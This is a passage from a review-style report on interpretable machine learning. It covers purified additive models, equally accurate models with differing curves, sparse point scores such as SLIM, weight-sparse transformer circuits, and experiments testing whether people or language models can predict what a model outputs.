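Lengerich and colleagues propose choosing the version in which every interaction is pure, meaning that it contains only variation in the outcome that no smaller set of features can account for. In this purified model, every row and column of a heatmap averages zero, and any effect that a single feature can account for appears in that feature's own graph.

Their algorithm moves averages out of the heatmap. Starting from version A, and treating all four types of flat as equally common, it works like this:

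1. The row for flats with a lift contains 0 and 40, which average 20. Subtract 20 from both cells and add 20 to the lift graph at "yes". The row now contains −20 and 20.
2. The column for lower floors contains 0 and −20, which average −10, and the column for upper floors contains 0 and 20, which average 10. Move these averages to the upper-floor graph.
3. The lift graph now has heights of 0 and 20. Move their average, 10, to the constant.

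The result is version C. Every amount subtracted from one place is added to another, so the predictions don't change. When the types of flat are not equally common, the algorithm may need several passes over the rows and columns, but Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly.

The result depends on how common each type of flat is. If lifts are equally common on all floors, the purified lift graph rises by 40 times the share of flats on upper floors. The rise is 20 in a town where half the flats are on upper floors, 36 where 90% are, and 4 where 10% are, although the function is the same in all three towns. The purified graph gives the average value of a lift among the flats in a particular town, which is useful but cannot be worked out from the function alone. Lengerich and colleagues say analysts should use the true distribution of the data, but concede that analysts seldom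 know it.

The choice of distribution matters in real models. Lengerich and colleagues trained additive models to imitate COMPAS, and the strength of the single-feature effects varied considerably with the distribution they assumed. In a model of patients in intensive care, different distributions gave different impressions of the risk when blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was near 50. Purification also corrected an error in a model of Californian house prices. The original heatmap of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, because it included effects of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas that belonged in the single-feature graphs.

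Purification helps least when an algorithm fits the single-feature curves first and then adds heatmaps to explain the remaining errors. In one such model, purification hardly changed the graph for age. It did change the graph for blood urea nitrogen, because this feature was involved in many interactions and the heatmaps had still absorbed part of its effect.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

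Analysts can use purification to choose between graphs of the same function, but they also have to choose between different functions, because several additive models can predict about equally well (such models form a Rashomon set). Chang and colleagues compared algorithms for fitting additive models without heatmaps on ten datasets. Splines, the fused lasso and two kinds of boosted trees averaged between 0.864 and 0.866, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. An unrestricted model, whose boosted trees could combine features, also averaged 0.866.

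But the graphs could differ greatly between models. On the data about defendants in Broward County, a spline model suggested a strong effect of race on the risk of reoffending. A version of boosting that improves the most useful feature at each step showed almost no effect and was slightly more accurate, at 0.745 against 0.743. The length of a defendant's stay in custody made no difference in the fused lasso, while in the spline model the risk rose steeply with it.

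Chang and colleagues attribute the disagreement about race to how many features each algorithm tends to use. Race is correlated with other features, so an algorithm that favours a few strong features can pick up racial differences through those and leave the race graph flat. An auditor checking that graph for bias would find none. Boosting that takes the features in turn spreads the effect across more features and gives race a visible curve.

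They also found that the version with the flat race graph was less accurate for some minorities. Its error was 0.5% higher than ordinary boosting's for all defendants together and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. However, the data included only 31 Asian defendants, and the error was 2.3% lower for the 11 Native Americans. A second dataset, on income, provides somewhat better evidence. There the error was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

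The choice of algorithm also determines which oddities in the data a reader can find. In records from intensive care, boosted trees and the fused lasso showed a sharp drop in risk where a measure of lung function was exactly 332. Doctors rarely take this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The smooth spline could not represent the drop, so it distorted the curve between 300 and 600. Boosted trees also showed dips in risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think this is because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. *Hidden risk from round numbers in clinical decisions* looks for such jumps among pneumonia patients, as signs that doctors are basing treatment on particular numbers.

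However, a graph can show a jump that is not in the data. Chang and colleagues also generated artificial outcomes for the same patients from a smooth blood pressure curve, so they knew the true shape. The boosted trees' graph still jumped abruptly at 225. In general, each algorithm recovered the true curves best when it had generated them. Chang and colleagues recommend boosted trees overall, and their group includes Caruana, who helped to develop the leading version. They acknowledge that they did not test small datasets, where smooth splines might have an advantage.

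These results are a problem for anyone who wants to learn about the world from the graphs, but less so for the claim that people can understand the models, since each graph correctly describes its own function. The spline model does raise or lower its predictions according to race, and the other model hardly does. But a researcher who fits only one model, which Chang and colleagues say is common in fields from ecology to medicine, cannot tell which features of a curve come from the algorithm.

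### Curves for uninformative features

Suppressor variables, which help a linear model only by removing noise from other features, cause the same problem in these graphs. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* that an additive model's graph can show a pronounced curve for a feature that has no association with the target. They found one such feature in a model of deaths in intensive care. Another feature was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the direction opposite to its association with death, so its curve would mislead readers about which patients are at risk.

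The proposed remedy, PatternGAM, extends the patterns that Haufe and colleagues developed for linear models. It takes each curve from the trained model and tests how well that curve predicts the target without the other features. It then stretches, shrinks or flips the curve to fit the target. If the feature has no association with the target, the curve becomes flat.

This shows more clearly which features are informative, but the new curves no longer add up to the model's predictions. Readers therefore have to choose between graphs that describe the function and graphs that describe each feature's relationship with the outcome, although people usually expect one set of graphs to do both. Haufe and colleagues point out that the standard reading of additive models implicitly assumes that the features are independent, in which case this conflict would not arise.

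### Tests with readers

The difficulties so far are about what people can validly infer from the graphs. Researchers have often been optimistic that people can at least read them. *NeurCAM* (2024), a paper on additive models for sorting data into groups, cites Hegselmann and colleagues (2020) to support the claim that decision makers in fields such as healthcare can easily understand curves and heatmaps.

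A small experiment from 2026 suggests that heatmaps are not so easy to read. It compared them with conditional curves, which show an interaction as several curves in one graph. For the bicycle rentals, the graph for the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers the prediction by 353 on any working day. In the model with heatmaps, the same move usually lowers it by 257 to 430, depending on the other features, and the reader has to combine all the heatmaps to find the exact amount.

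With conditional curves, the hour also determines which temperature curve applies, so moving from 6 am to 7 am changes the contribution of temperature too. A dotted line on the graph for the hour marks this hidden jump, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals. Models with conditional curves were also less accurate overall than a leading method with heatmaps, which beat them on 11 of 24 datasets and lost on one, though they never did worse than plain additive models.

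In the experiment, 25 people answered questions about how the predicted number of rentals changes with the hour, once using conditional curves and once using a curve with heatmaps. They got 54% of the answers right with the conditional curves and 34% with the heatmaps. The 13 participants who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning got 65.4% right with the conditional curves and 30.8% with the heatmaps. When the question was how long it takes for the hour to lower the prediction, 40% of all participants' answers were right with the conditional curves and 12% with the heatmaps.

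If everyone answered the same number of questions, the other 12 participants got about 42% right with the conditional curves and 37% with the heatmaps, so most of the advantage came from people who already knew the field. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports that expertise did not improve accuracy with heatmaps, although 25 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers were testing their own method, and they did not counterbalance the order or the dataset, so practice, tiredness or an easier dataset could explain part of the difference. Still, people with advanced knowledge answered fewer than a third of the heatmap questions correctly, so heatmaps do not seem easy to understand.

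Different people may also need different graphs. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* with 108 people with management experience, who played managers at a bicycle rental company. They prepared 92 additive models with similar accuracy. Some left out features, some had more heatmaps or more detailed curves, and some forced a curve to move in only one direction. Participants rated how helpful various models were. An algorithm used the ratings to choose a final model for each of 53 participants, while the other 55 got one at random.

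The algorithm chose 44 different models for the 53 people, which Rosenberger and colleagues interpret as a sign that people have distinct needs. This is weak evidence by itself, because 53 random choices from 92 models would produce about 40 different ones. Individuals were often consistent in their ratings, which is stronger evidence. For example, some always liked or always disliked models with a certain number of heatmaps.

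Personalising the choice of model made no measurable difference to what people learned. Each participant wrote down five insights for the company, and the researchers scored each one from 0 to 6 for how specific it was, how well it used the business context and how complex the analysis was. The average was 1.82 with personalised models and 1.88 with random ones. The groups also reported similar mental effort and gave the models equally high ratings for usefulness. Most of the insights only described the graphs, for example by noting that rentals were "busiest on Friday and Saturday".

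## Sparse models and limits on size

Rules, coefficients and graphs become harder to follow as their number grows, as in the readmission model with more than 4,000 terms. Many researchers therefore require a model to have a readable form and also to be sparse, meaning that it uses few features, rules or non-zero coefficients.

In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013) argue for small models on the usual psychological grounds that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two, and are bad at judging how three or more variables are related. They also warn that sparsity is only one aspect of interpretability, since the statement "rhinoceroses can fly" is short and clear but nobody would believe it. They therefore let analysts fix the sign of a coefficient in advance, so that a model cannot contradict what experts already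 know.

### How the LASSO removes features

Least squares almost never gives a coefficient of exactly zero. The LASSO, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani published in 1996, adds a penalty that produces zeros:

minimise (average squared error) + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b_d|)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, so its pressure on a coefficient fades as the coefficient gets close to zero. The LASSO's pressure stays constant, which pushes the coefficients of weak features all the way to zero. If all the variables are standardised and the features are uncorrelated, the LASSO moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and stops there, while ridge regression divides every coefficient by 1 + α:

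| Least squares | LASSO (λ = 0.4) | Ridge (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.07 |

When features are strongly correlated, the LASSO tends to keep one and drop the others. In the earlier example of a flat measured by both a surveyor and the seller, least squares gave the measurements weights of 1.40 and −0.60. With λ = 0.1, the LASSO gives the surveyor's measurement a weight of 0.76 and the seller's a weight of zero. This removes the negative weight, and the model still explains 65.4% of the variation in price, compared with 66.3% for least squares. But the seller's measurement is almost as closely related to price as the surveyor's (the correlations are 0.79 and 0.81). If another sample reversed those two figures, the LASSO would keep the seller's measurement instead. A zero coefficient therefore doesn't mean that a feature is unrelated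 to the target, nor does a non-zero one prove a relationship, since a sparse model can still contain a suppressor.

The LASSO penalises the total size of the coefficients as a stand-in for their number, because counting them directly makes the search much harder. With 33 features, there are 237,336 ways to choose five, and each choice still needs weights. However, penalising size also shrinks the coefficients that the LASSO keeps, as the first row of the table shows. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, also point out that the LASSO is guaranteed to find the best sparse model only under conditions that rarely hold in practice.

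### A point score worked by hand

Ustun and Rudin's own method, SLIM, does count the coefficients:

minimise (share of cases misclassified) + C₀ × (number of non-zero coefficients)

The coefficients must be small whole numbers, for instance between −10 and 10. C₀ is the most training accuracy that the analyst will give up to remove one feature. If C₀ is 0.01, a feature has to raise training accuracy by at least one percentage point to stay in the model.

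Doctors used point scores long before SLIM. CHADS₂, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. A panel of doctors agreed on these points without fitting them to data.

With the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, Ustun and Rudin used SLIM to build a score for obstructive sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They had records of 1,922 patients with 33 yes-or-no features. The doctors wanted at most 20% false alarms, no signs that contradicted medical knowledge, and at most five features, so that they could explain the model to colleagues quickly. This is the result:

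| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index of at least 30 | 2 |
| Body mass index of at least 40 | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

The model predicts apnea if the total is above 1. A 45-year-old man with normal blood pressure and a body mass index of 32 scores 2, so the model predicts apnea. A woman with the same details scores −4, so it predicts no apnea. A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 27 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so it predicts apnea.

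The general pattern is harder to see. For men, any one of the listed facts is enough, so the difference between 2 points and 4 never matters. A woman needs 8 points to make up for the −6, and she gets them from any two of three facts: being 60 or over, having high blood pressure, and having a body mass index of at least 40.

The doctors also summarised the score in words. According to their summary, the model predicts apnea in a woman if her body mass index is at least 40 and she is at least 60 or has high blood pressure. This leaves out the 65-year-old woman above. The doctors made this mistake even though they had helped to set the model's requirements and the model has only five rows. Anyone with a pencil can find the mistake in a few minutes, which is an advantage of short models. But it also suggests that people can calculate all of a tiny model's predictions and still misdescribe what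 it does.

The limit of five features reduced accuracy somewhat. On new patients, the SLIM score detected 61.4% of those with apnea and wrongly flagged 20.9% of those without it. A ridge model with 30 features detected 66.0% with about the same false alarm rate. The best LASSO model that met all the doctors' conditions detected only 29.3%, and LASSO needed at least eight features to detect as many cases as SLIM.

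### Optimal sparse trees

The same approach works for decision trees, with the number of endpoints in place of the number of coefficients. Greedy programs are bad at finding small trees because some questions are useful only in combination. Suppose the right answer is yes when exactly one of two features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Asking about either feature alone does no better than guessing, so a greedy program may start with a weakly related third feature and grow a much larger tree than necessary.

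GOSDT, one of the methods that Billa and colleagues benchmarked, avoids this by searching for the best tree as a whole, much as CORELS does for rule lists. They describe its trees as smaller than greedy ones and similarly accurate. But GOSDT requires yes-or-no features, and its trees can contain redundant conditions, as the one for noughts and crosses did. Billa and colleagues also found that methods designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

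### What a count measures

Size is easy to measure, but the units differ between types of model. Ustun and Rudin counted coefficients for linear models, endpoints for trees and rules for rule sets. For completeness, they also gave black boxes a size, equal to the number of features in the dataset. In the apnea study, this gave a support vector machine with curved boundaries a size of 33 and one of the decision trees a size of 39, but the smaller number does not mean that the support vector machine is easier to understand.

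The same function can have very different sizes in different types of model. For the rule "diagnose the disease if at least five of these ten symptoms are present", a point score needs ten coefficients, all equal to 1. A set of rules needs 252, one for each combination of five symptoms, and a tree needs 462 endpoints. Other functions are better suited to trees. For example, a flat in the centre might be expensive if it has a lift, and a flat elsewhere if it has a garden. A tree needs four endpoints for this, while no point score based on these three features can reproduce it. Billa and colleagues concluded that interpretability cannot be compared consistently and objectively across types of model, so they compared their sixteen methods mainly on accuracy.

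One measure of size may not be enough, even for models of the same type. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, measure both the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. They predicted household income using an American survey of 4,000 people. A tree with four rules explained 28% of the variation in income among new people, and an ensemble of 500 trees, equivalent to 32,000 rules, explained 55%. Their method then selected ten rules from the ensemble and shortened many of them, and these ten still explained 50%. Exactly one of the tree's four rules applies to each person, but several of the ten extracted rules can apply at once, and the reader has to add up their contributions.

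There is no principled limit on size either. The figure of seven items describes how much people can keep in mind, but someone who has a score on paper doesn't need to memorise it. The sleep laboratory's limit of five reflected how much time doctors have. Liu and colleagues found in a dataset about wind that accuracy rose sharply up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that, which is a good reason to stop at 16 but is unrelated to what readers can understand. A limit based on understanding would have to come from experiments with readers, which are the subject of "Whether readers can predict what a model will output".

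### Short models with obscure features

Lipton objected to linear models because they often need heavily engineered features to match a deep network. Such feature engineering can make almost any model look small, because it moves complexity from the model into the definitions of its inputs. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* therefore distinguishes model interpretability, which concerns the model's structure, from variable interpretability, which concerns whether people understand the features.

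The paper's own method shows how these can conflict. It builds small decision trees that assign unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes, and it is designed to make the assignments independent of sensitive attributes such as citizenship. Before fitting a tree, the method adjusts each feature according to a person's rank within their own group. The tree stays small, but its thresholds are no longer in meaningful units, such as francs for earnings. Converting them back to the original units produces a separate tree for each group, because the same rank corresponds to different amounts in different groups. In an invented example, one adjusted threshold might become 5,000 francs for citizens and 4,200 for foreigners.

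A caseworker would probably prefer several trees with familiar features to a single tree with adjusted ones, even though the single tree is smaller. But engineered features can also make a model easier to understand. In the auction example, using the difference between the bid and the reserve price reduced 50 rules to one question, and that difference is easy to understand.

### Scoring the steps that lead to a model

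*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure that takes account of how people read a model. People usually present a linear model one coefficient at a time and a tree one question at a time. The measure therefore treats a model as the last in a series of simpler models, each an "interpretable step" away from the one before. A step changes one coefficient in a linear model or adds one question to a tree. If every step counts the same, the smallest number of steps needed to reach a model is its number of non-zero coefficients or questions, so ordinary sparsity is a special case of the measure.

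They argue that the quality of the intermediate models should matter too. In their example, a linear model predicts a child's age from height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9. The most accurate model is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, in standardised units. A presenter could introduce either coefficient first. Starting with height gives a rough but sensible model, while starting with weight gives one that predicts heavier children are younger. The weight-only model has an error of 4.74, more than twice the error of using neither feature (2.04).

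To score a route, they add up the errors c₁, c₂, … of the models along it:

score = γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + …

A lower score means a more interpretable route, and a model's score is that of its best route. The number γ determines how much the early steps matter compared with the later ones. The third route below picks the best possible model at each step, and so ends with a slightly different formula:

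| Route | Error after step 1 | Error after step 2 | Score, γ = 1 | Score, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, then weight | 1.13 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 36.3 |
| Weight, then height | 4.74 | 0.25 | 4.99 | 72.4 |
| Best model at each step | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 43.2 |

Starting with weight is always worse than starting with height, although both routes reach the same model in two steps. Whether the third route is better than the first depends on γ, and Bertsimas and colleagues say that this choice is specific to the user. When γ is very large, the number of steps dominates and the measure reduces to sparsity.

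The "price of interpretability" is the accuracy that an analyst gives up for a better interpretability score. In data on Californian schools, Bertsimas and colleagues started from a model that predicted test scores only from the share of pupils with subsidised lunches. Its error was 0.122, compared with a minimum of 0.095 using all the features. They reduced the error to 0.097 in four steps: adding the district's income, adjusting the lunch coefficient to account for income, adding the share of pupils learning English, and adding the spending per pupil. The new model's error is 0.002 above the minimum, and an analyst can explain the model as a series of changes to the old one.

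This measure describes reading better than a simple count does, and it helps with coefficients like −0.94, which make more sense as corrections to something the reader has already seen. But the score depends only on the errors of the models along the route, so replacing height with an obscure mixture of measurements would improve it if the first model became more accurate. The definition of a step also differs between linear models and trees, which makes it hard to compare types of model. Bertsimas and colleagues derived the measure from assumptions about how people read and did not test it on readers.

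### Many short models for the same data

In Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Leo Breiman named an effect in data analysis after it, having noticed that many different models often describe a dataset about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models f in a class whose average error L(f) on the training data is close to the lowest possible:

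L(f) ≤ L(best model) + θ

Here θ is the difference in error that the analyst is willing to ignore.

Semenova and colleagues use the Rashomon set, the set of good models within a larger class, to explain why simple models are so often accurate. If simple models are spread throughout the class, so that every complex model has a simple one that behaves much like it, then a large enough Rashomon set must include some simple ones. They suggest running several standard algorithms before searching for a simple model. Similar accuracy from all of them may indicate a large Rashomon set, in which case the search is more likely to be worthwhile.

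They also examined 52 public datasets, using trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. In every dataset, the lowest error fell as the models became more complex, then levelled off as the share of good models in the class started to shrink. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) links this pattern to noise in the data, and argues that analysts who suspect noise can expect simpler models to do well. These findings do not guarantee a good simple model for any particular task, as the additive model's poor results on letter recognition showed.

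If one short, accurate model exists, there are often many. For example, if each of the five features in a point score has a close substitute, there are 2⁵ = 32 scores of the same length and about the same accuracy, and some pairs of them have no features in common.

Semenova and colleagues point out that a large Rashomon set may include models that are sparse, treat groups fairly, or rely on features that people trust. A hospital, for example, could choose a score that uses only facts its nurses already record. But having many models to choose from also lets an analyst pick one because its explanation is convenient. Semenova and colleagues note a connection with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives the result they want.

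Breiman thought that most finite datasets have many good descriptions and no single best model. A reader who sees one five-feature score cannot conclude that those features matter more than the ones it leaves out. Some researchers calculate how important a feature is in each of the good models. If it is important in all of them, that is much stronger evidence that it matters than its presence in one. This evidence comes from analysing the whole set of models, so nobody could get it by reading any one of them, however short.

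### Neural networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied the same standard to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

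The models learned to continue Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a later part of the network copied that information to the end of the text.

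Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and correctly predicted that the full model would then close nested lists wrongly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Successfully predicting an unexpected failure is much better evidence that people understand a circuit than its small number of connections.

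Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build the most advanced models this way. Each of the three circuits they studied in detail took about a day of a researcher's time. They concede that their main measure, the number of connections in a circuit, does not fully capture what people mean by interpretability.

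*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on models trained on simple stories, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but found that the circuits can misrepresent the model. The method for extracting circuits even found one for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit had only about 30 nodes and was right more than 95% of the time. In another test, the model had to choose between "him" and "her" in sentences with two names. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the correct word an average probability of 81%, while many of the extracted circuits gave it a probability near zero. The paper attributes these problems to the extraction method, not to sparse training. Still, such a circuit is a simplified copy of part of the model, and it can mislead a reader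 in the same way as other post-hoc explanations.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights rather than circuits. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. A rule passed only if it accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect, applied to no more than half of the text, and held up reliably on new text. About 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that passed, compared with 9.6% in a second sparse model, 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in another dense model. Sparsity helped a great deal, but most of the non-zero weights still had no short description that worked. The rules that passed also describe only when a weight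 matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

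## Whether readers can predict what a model will output

Researchers who limit a model's size assume that people can use a short model but can't follow a long one. They can test this by showing people a model and asking what it will predict. The test also lets them measure what Lipton calls simulatability, a person's ability to work through the whole model in reasonable time.

### What the tests ask

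The reader sees the model, as a formula, a diagram or a list of rules, together with the details of one case. Most questions ask for the model's output, the effect of a change in the input, or the input needed to get a particular output. Here are the answers for the 60 m² flat 2 km from the centre, using the linear formula and the decision tree from the start of this report (prices are in thousands of euros):

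| Question | Formula: 50 + 4 × area − 10 × distance | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| What price does the model predict? | 270 | 300 |
| How would the price change if the flat were 5 m² larger? | It would rise by 20 | It would stay the same |
| How large must the flat be for a price of at least 400? | 92.5 m² | 80 m² |

It is easy to find which inputs lead to a high price with the tree, because a reader can look for a high price among its endpoints and follow the path back. With the formula, the reader has to solve an equation.

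Researchers usually record the share of correct answers, the time taken and people's confidence. The share of correct answers means little without a baseline. If a model predicts survival for 95% of patients, someone who always answers "survives" will be right 95% of the time without looking at the model. People may also guess the output from what they know about the topic. Many experiments therefore balance how often each answer is correct and use invented topics.

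Someone who passes such a test can follow the model's steps on the test cases but may still not know how the model behaves overall. The doctors who misdescribed the five-row apnea score could presumably have added up the points for any patient. Conversely, a buyer may notice that the price formula gives higher prices to large, central flats and still get the multiplication wrong.

### Tables, trees and rules

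*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four ways of writing a model, namely trees, ordinary if-then rules, oblique rules and decision tables. Oblique rules have conditions that use weighted sums, such as "if 2 × income − debt is above 30". A decision table lists combinations of conditions with their predictions. The flat-price tree would become a table with four rows, and exactly one row would apply to each flat.

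The participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. For questions about credit scoring, they classified cases, checked statements against a model, and decided whether two models were equivalent. They answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with the other formats, and also found tables the easiest to use. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) also report in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* that larger models led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers. Logical questions, such as checking a statement against the model, were considerably harder than classifying a case.

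The layout of a rule set can affect how quickly people answer questions about it. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, showed each of 338 people the same 18 rules in one of four layouts. One layout was ordinary text, and the other three put each feature in its own column, as in a table. Participants answered questions about patterns across the rules, such as the most common prediction among rules that apply to someone with high calcium. They took over 40 seconds per question with ordinary text and about 19 seconds less with columns, and accuracy was close to 100% with both. On a second set of questions, which gave a prediction and asked about the features, people using columns were between 7 and 11 seconds faster.

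The difficulty also depends on which part of the model a question involves. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people 98 questions about decision trees of various shapes. Difficulty depended most on how far down the tree a person had to go to find the answer, more than on the number of endpoints, which researchers often use to measure a tree's complexity. A large tree can therefore be easy to use for a case that reaches an endpoint after two tests.

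### Length, new concepts and repetition

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They hand-wrote decision sets about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. Under one rule, an alien that is calm, or grumpy in rainy weather, wants dairy or vegetables. Participants had to recommend something suitable, check a recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation suited it.

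Six experiments varied the number of rules from two to ten, the number of new concepts from one to five, and how often the same condition appeared. A new concept is a combination of conditions that the reader has to work out before applying a rule. In a model of flat prices, "desirable" might mean "central with a lift, or with a garden".

Each new concept added about six seconds to the time for a correct answer, so five concepts took over 20 seconds longer than one. Each extra rule added only about one second, and this was statistically significant in just one of the two settings. Repeated conditions added at most about two seconds each, which could have been chance. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions every time than when the rules named a concept once and reused the name, the opposite of what Lage and colleagues had expected. Counting rules can therefore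 be misleading, because an analyst who shortens the rules by defining new terms may make the model slower to use.

None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took more time over harder questions. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, participants were less likely to answer correctly when asked about the effect of a change than when asked for a simple recommendation. Their odds of being correct were about a quarter as high in the medical setting and less than a fifth as high in the food setting. Guessing cannot explain this, since questions about changes had only two possible answers, so they were easier to guess.

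The high accuracy comes from only 367 of the 900 people recruited. Most of the others were excluded because they had not answered enough practice questions correctly. Many of them were probably rushing to get paid, as Lage and colleagues suggest, but some may have been unable to read the rules. The experiments therefore show what slows down people who can use a decision set, but provide much less evidence about how many people can.

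### Counting operations

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, compared decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks small enough to work through by hand. They trained the models on artificial data with two, three or five features, named only by letters. Participants saw the trees as diagrams and the other two types as worksheets that listed which numbers to multiply and add, with blanks for the results. They first worked out the model's yes-or-no output for one case. They then had to give its output for a case with one slightly different input, with their earlier calculations still visible but no new worksheet.

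Half of the correct answers were "yes", and the small change reversed the model's answer half the time, so people who guessed would be right about 50% of the time on each question and 25% of the time on both. Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly:

| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
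|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed case | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both cases | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues conclude that trees and logistic regression are interpretable for individual cases and small changes to them, but that neural networks are not, because their 54% could be due to chance. This agrees with common opinion, but the standard is low, since a model counts as interpretable if people do better than guessing on both questions. If everyone who could not work out the output for the original case guessed, only about 54% of participants could work it out for the tree, 27% for logistic regression and 20% for the network. So perhaps three in four people could not calculate the output of a linear model with at most five features, even with a worksheet.

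The worksheets also made logistic regression and neural networks look much alike, and the difference between them on the original case was not statistically significant. Once someone has broken a calculation into small steps, the type of model may matter less than the number of steps. Slack and colleagues tested this by counting the operations a computer performs for each prediction. In one of their trees, a path with five questions took 17 operations and a path with ten took 32.

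People took longer as the number of operations increased. Accuracy clearly fell with more operations for trees, but not for the other two types, perhaps because those models covered a narrower range of sizes. Because participants consistently failed on the largest networks, Slack and colleagues suggested a limit of around 100 operations. They did not test other models of that size, so something other than size could have made the networks difficult. Their count also treats looking up a value as equal to multiplying two decimals, which is much harder for a person.

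None of these experiments gives a universal limit on size. Lage and colleagues' participants handled ten rules when they took their time, whereas many of Slack and colleagues' participants failed on a formula with a few coefficients. Slack and colleagues describe their tasks as a minimum requirement. If people cannot do them, the model does not qualify as interpretable for individual cases, but success does not prove that people understand the whole model. The bicycle-rental experiment with heatmaps showed that people can also struggle with graphs.

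### Language models as readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and software now does much of the fitting and interpreting of models. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether a language model can answer questions about a predictive model from its printed text. They wrote 200 questions, drawing on earlier human experiments, including those by Lage and colleagues.

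Each test starts with artificial data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with a third feature that has no effect. A program fits a predictive model to the data and prints it as text, for example as an equation with its coefficients. The language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives only this text and one question. Its answer counts as correct if it is close enough to the right one, and the predictive model's score is the share of correct answers.

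The questions fall into six groups. The percentages below are average pass rates across all the predictive models, on questions kept aside for the final evaluation:

| Group | Questions | An easier kind | A harder kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter | 32 | Which feature contributes most in this case? (94%) | Which feature has no effect? (7%) |
| Output for a given input | 43 | All of seven to nine features are in use (90%) | The formula includes a constant (26%) |
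| Effect of a change | 32 | A change of less than one unit (95%) | A change of several units (19%) |
| Input needed for a given output | 28 | The data follow a straight line (64%) | The formula includes a constant (24%) |
| Structure of the model | 28 | Where is the prediction roughly constant? (86%) | Which value of a feature gives the highest prediction? (33%) |
| Output of complicated functions | 37 | Several features are multiplied together (93%) | The output decays exponentially (25%) |

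Each percentage is based on only two or three questions, so small differences mean little, but the percentages within each group vary widely. Testing only whether readers can name the leading feature would give a far better impression of these models than asking which feature has no effect.

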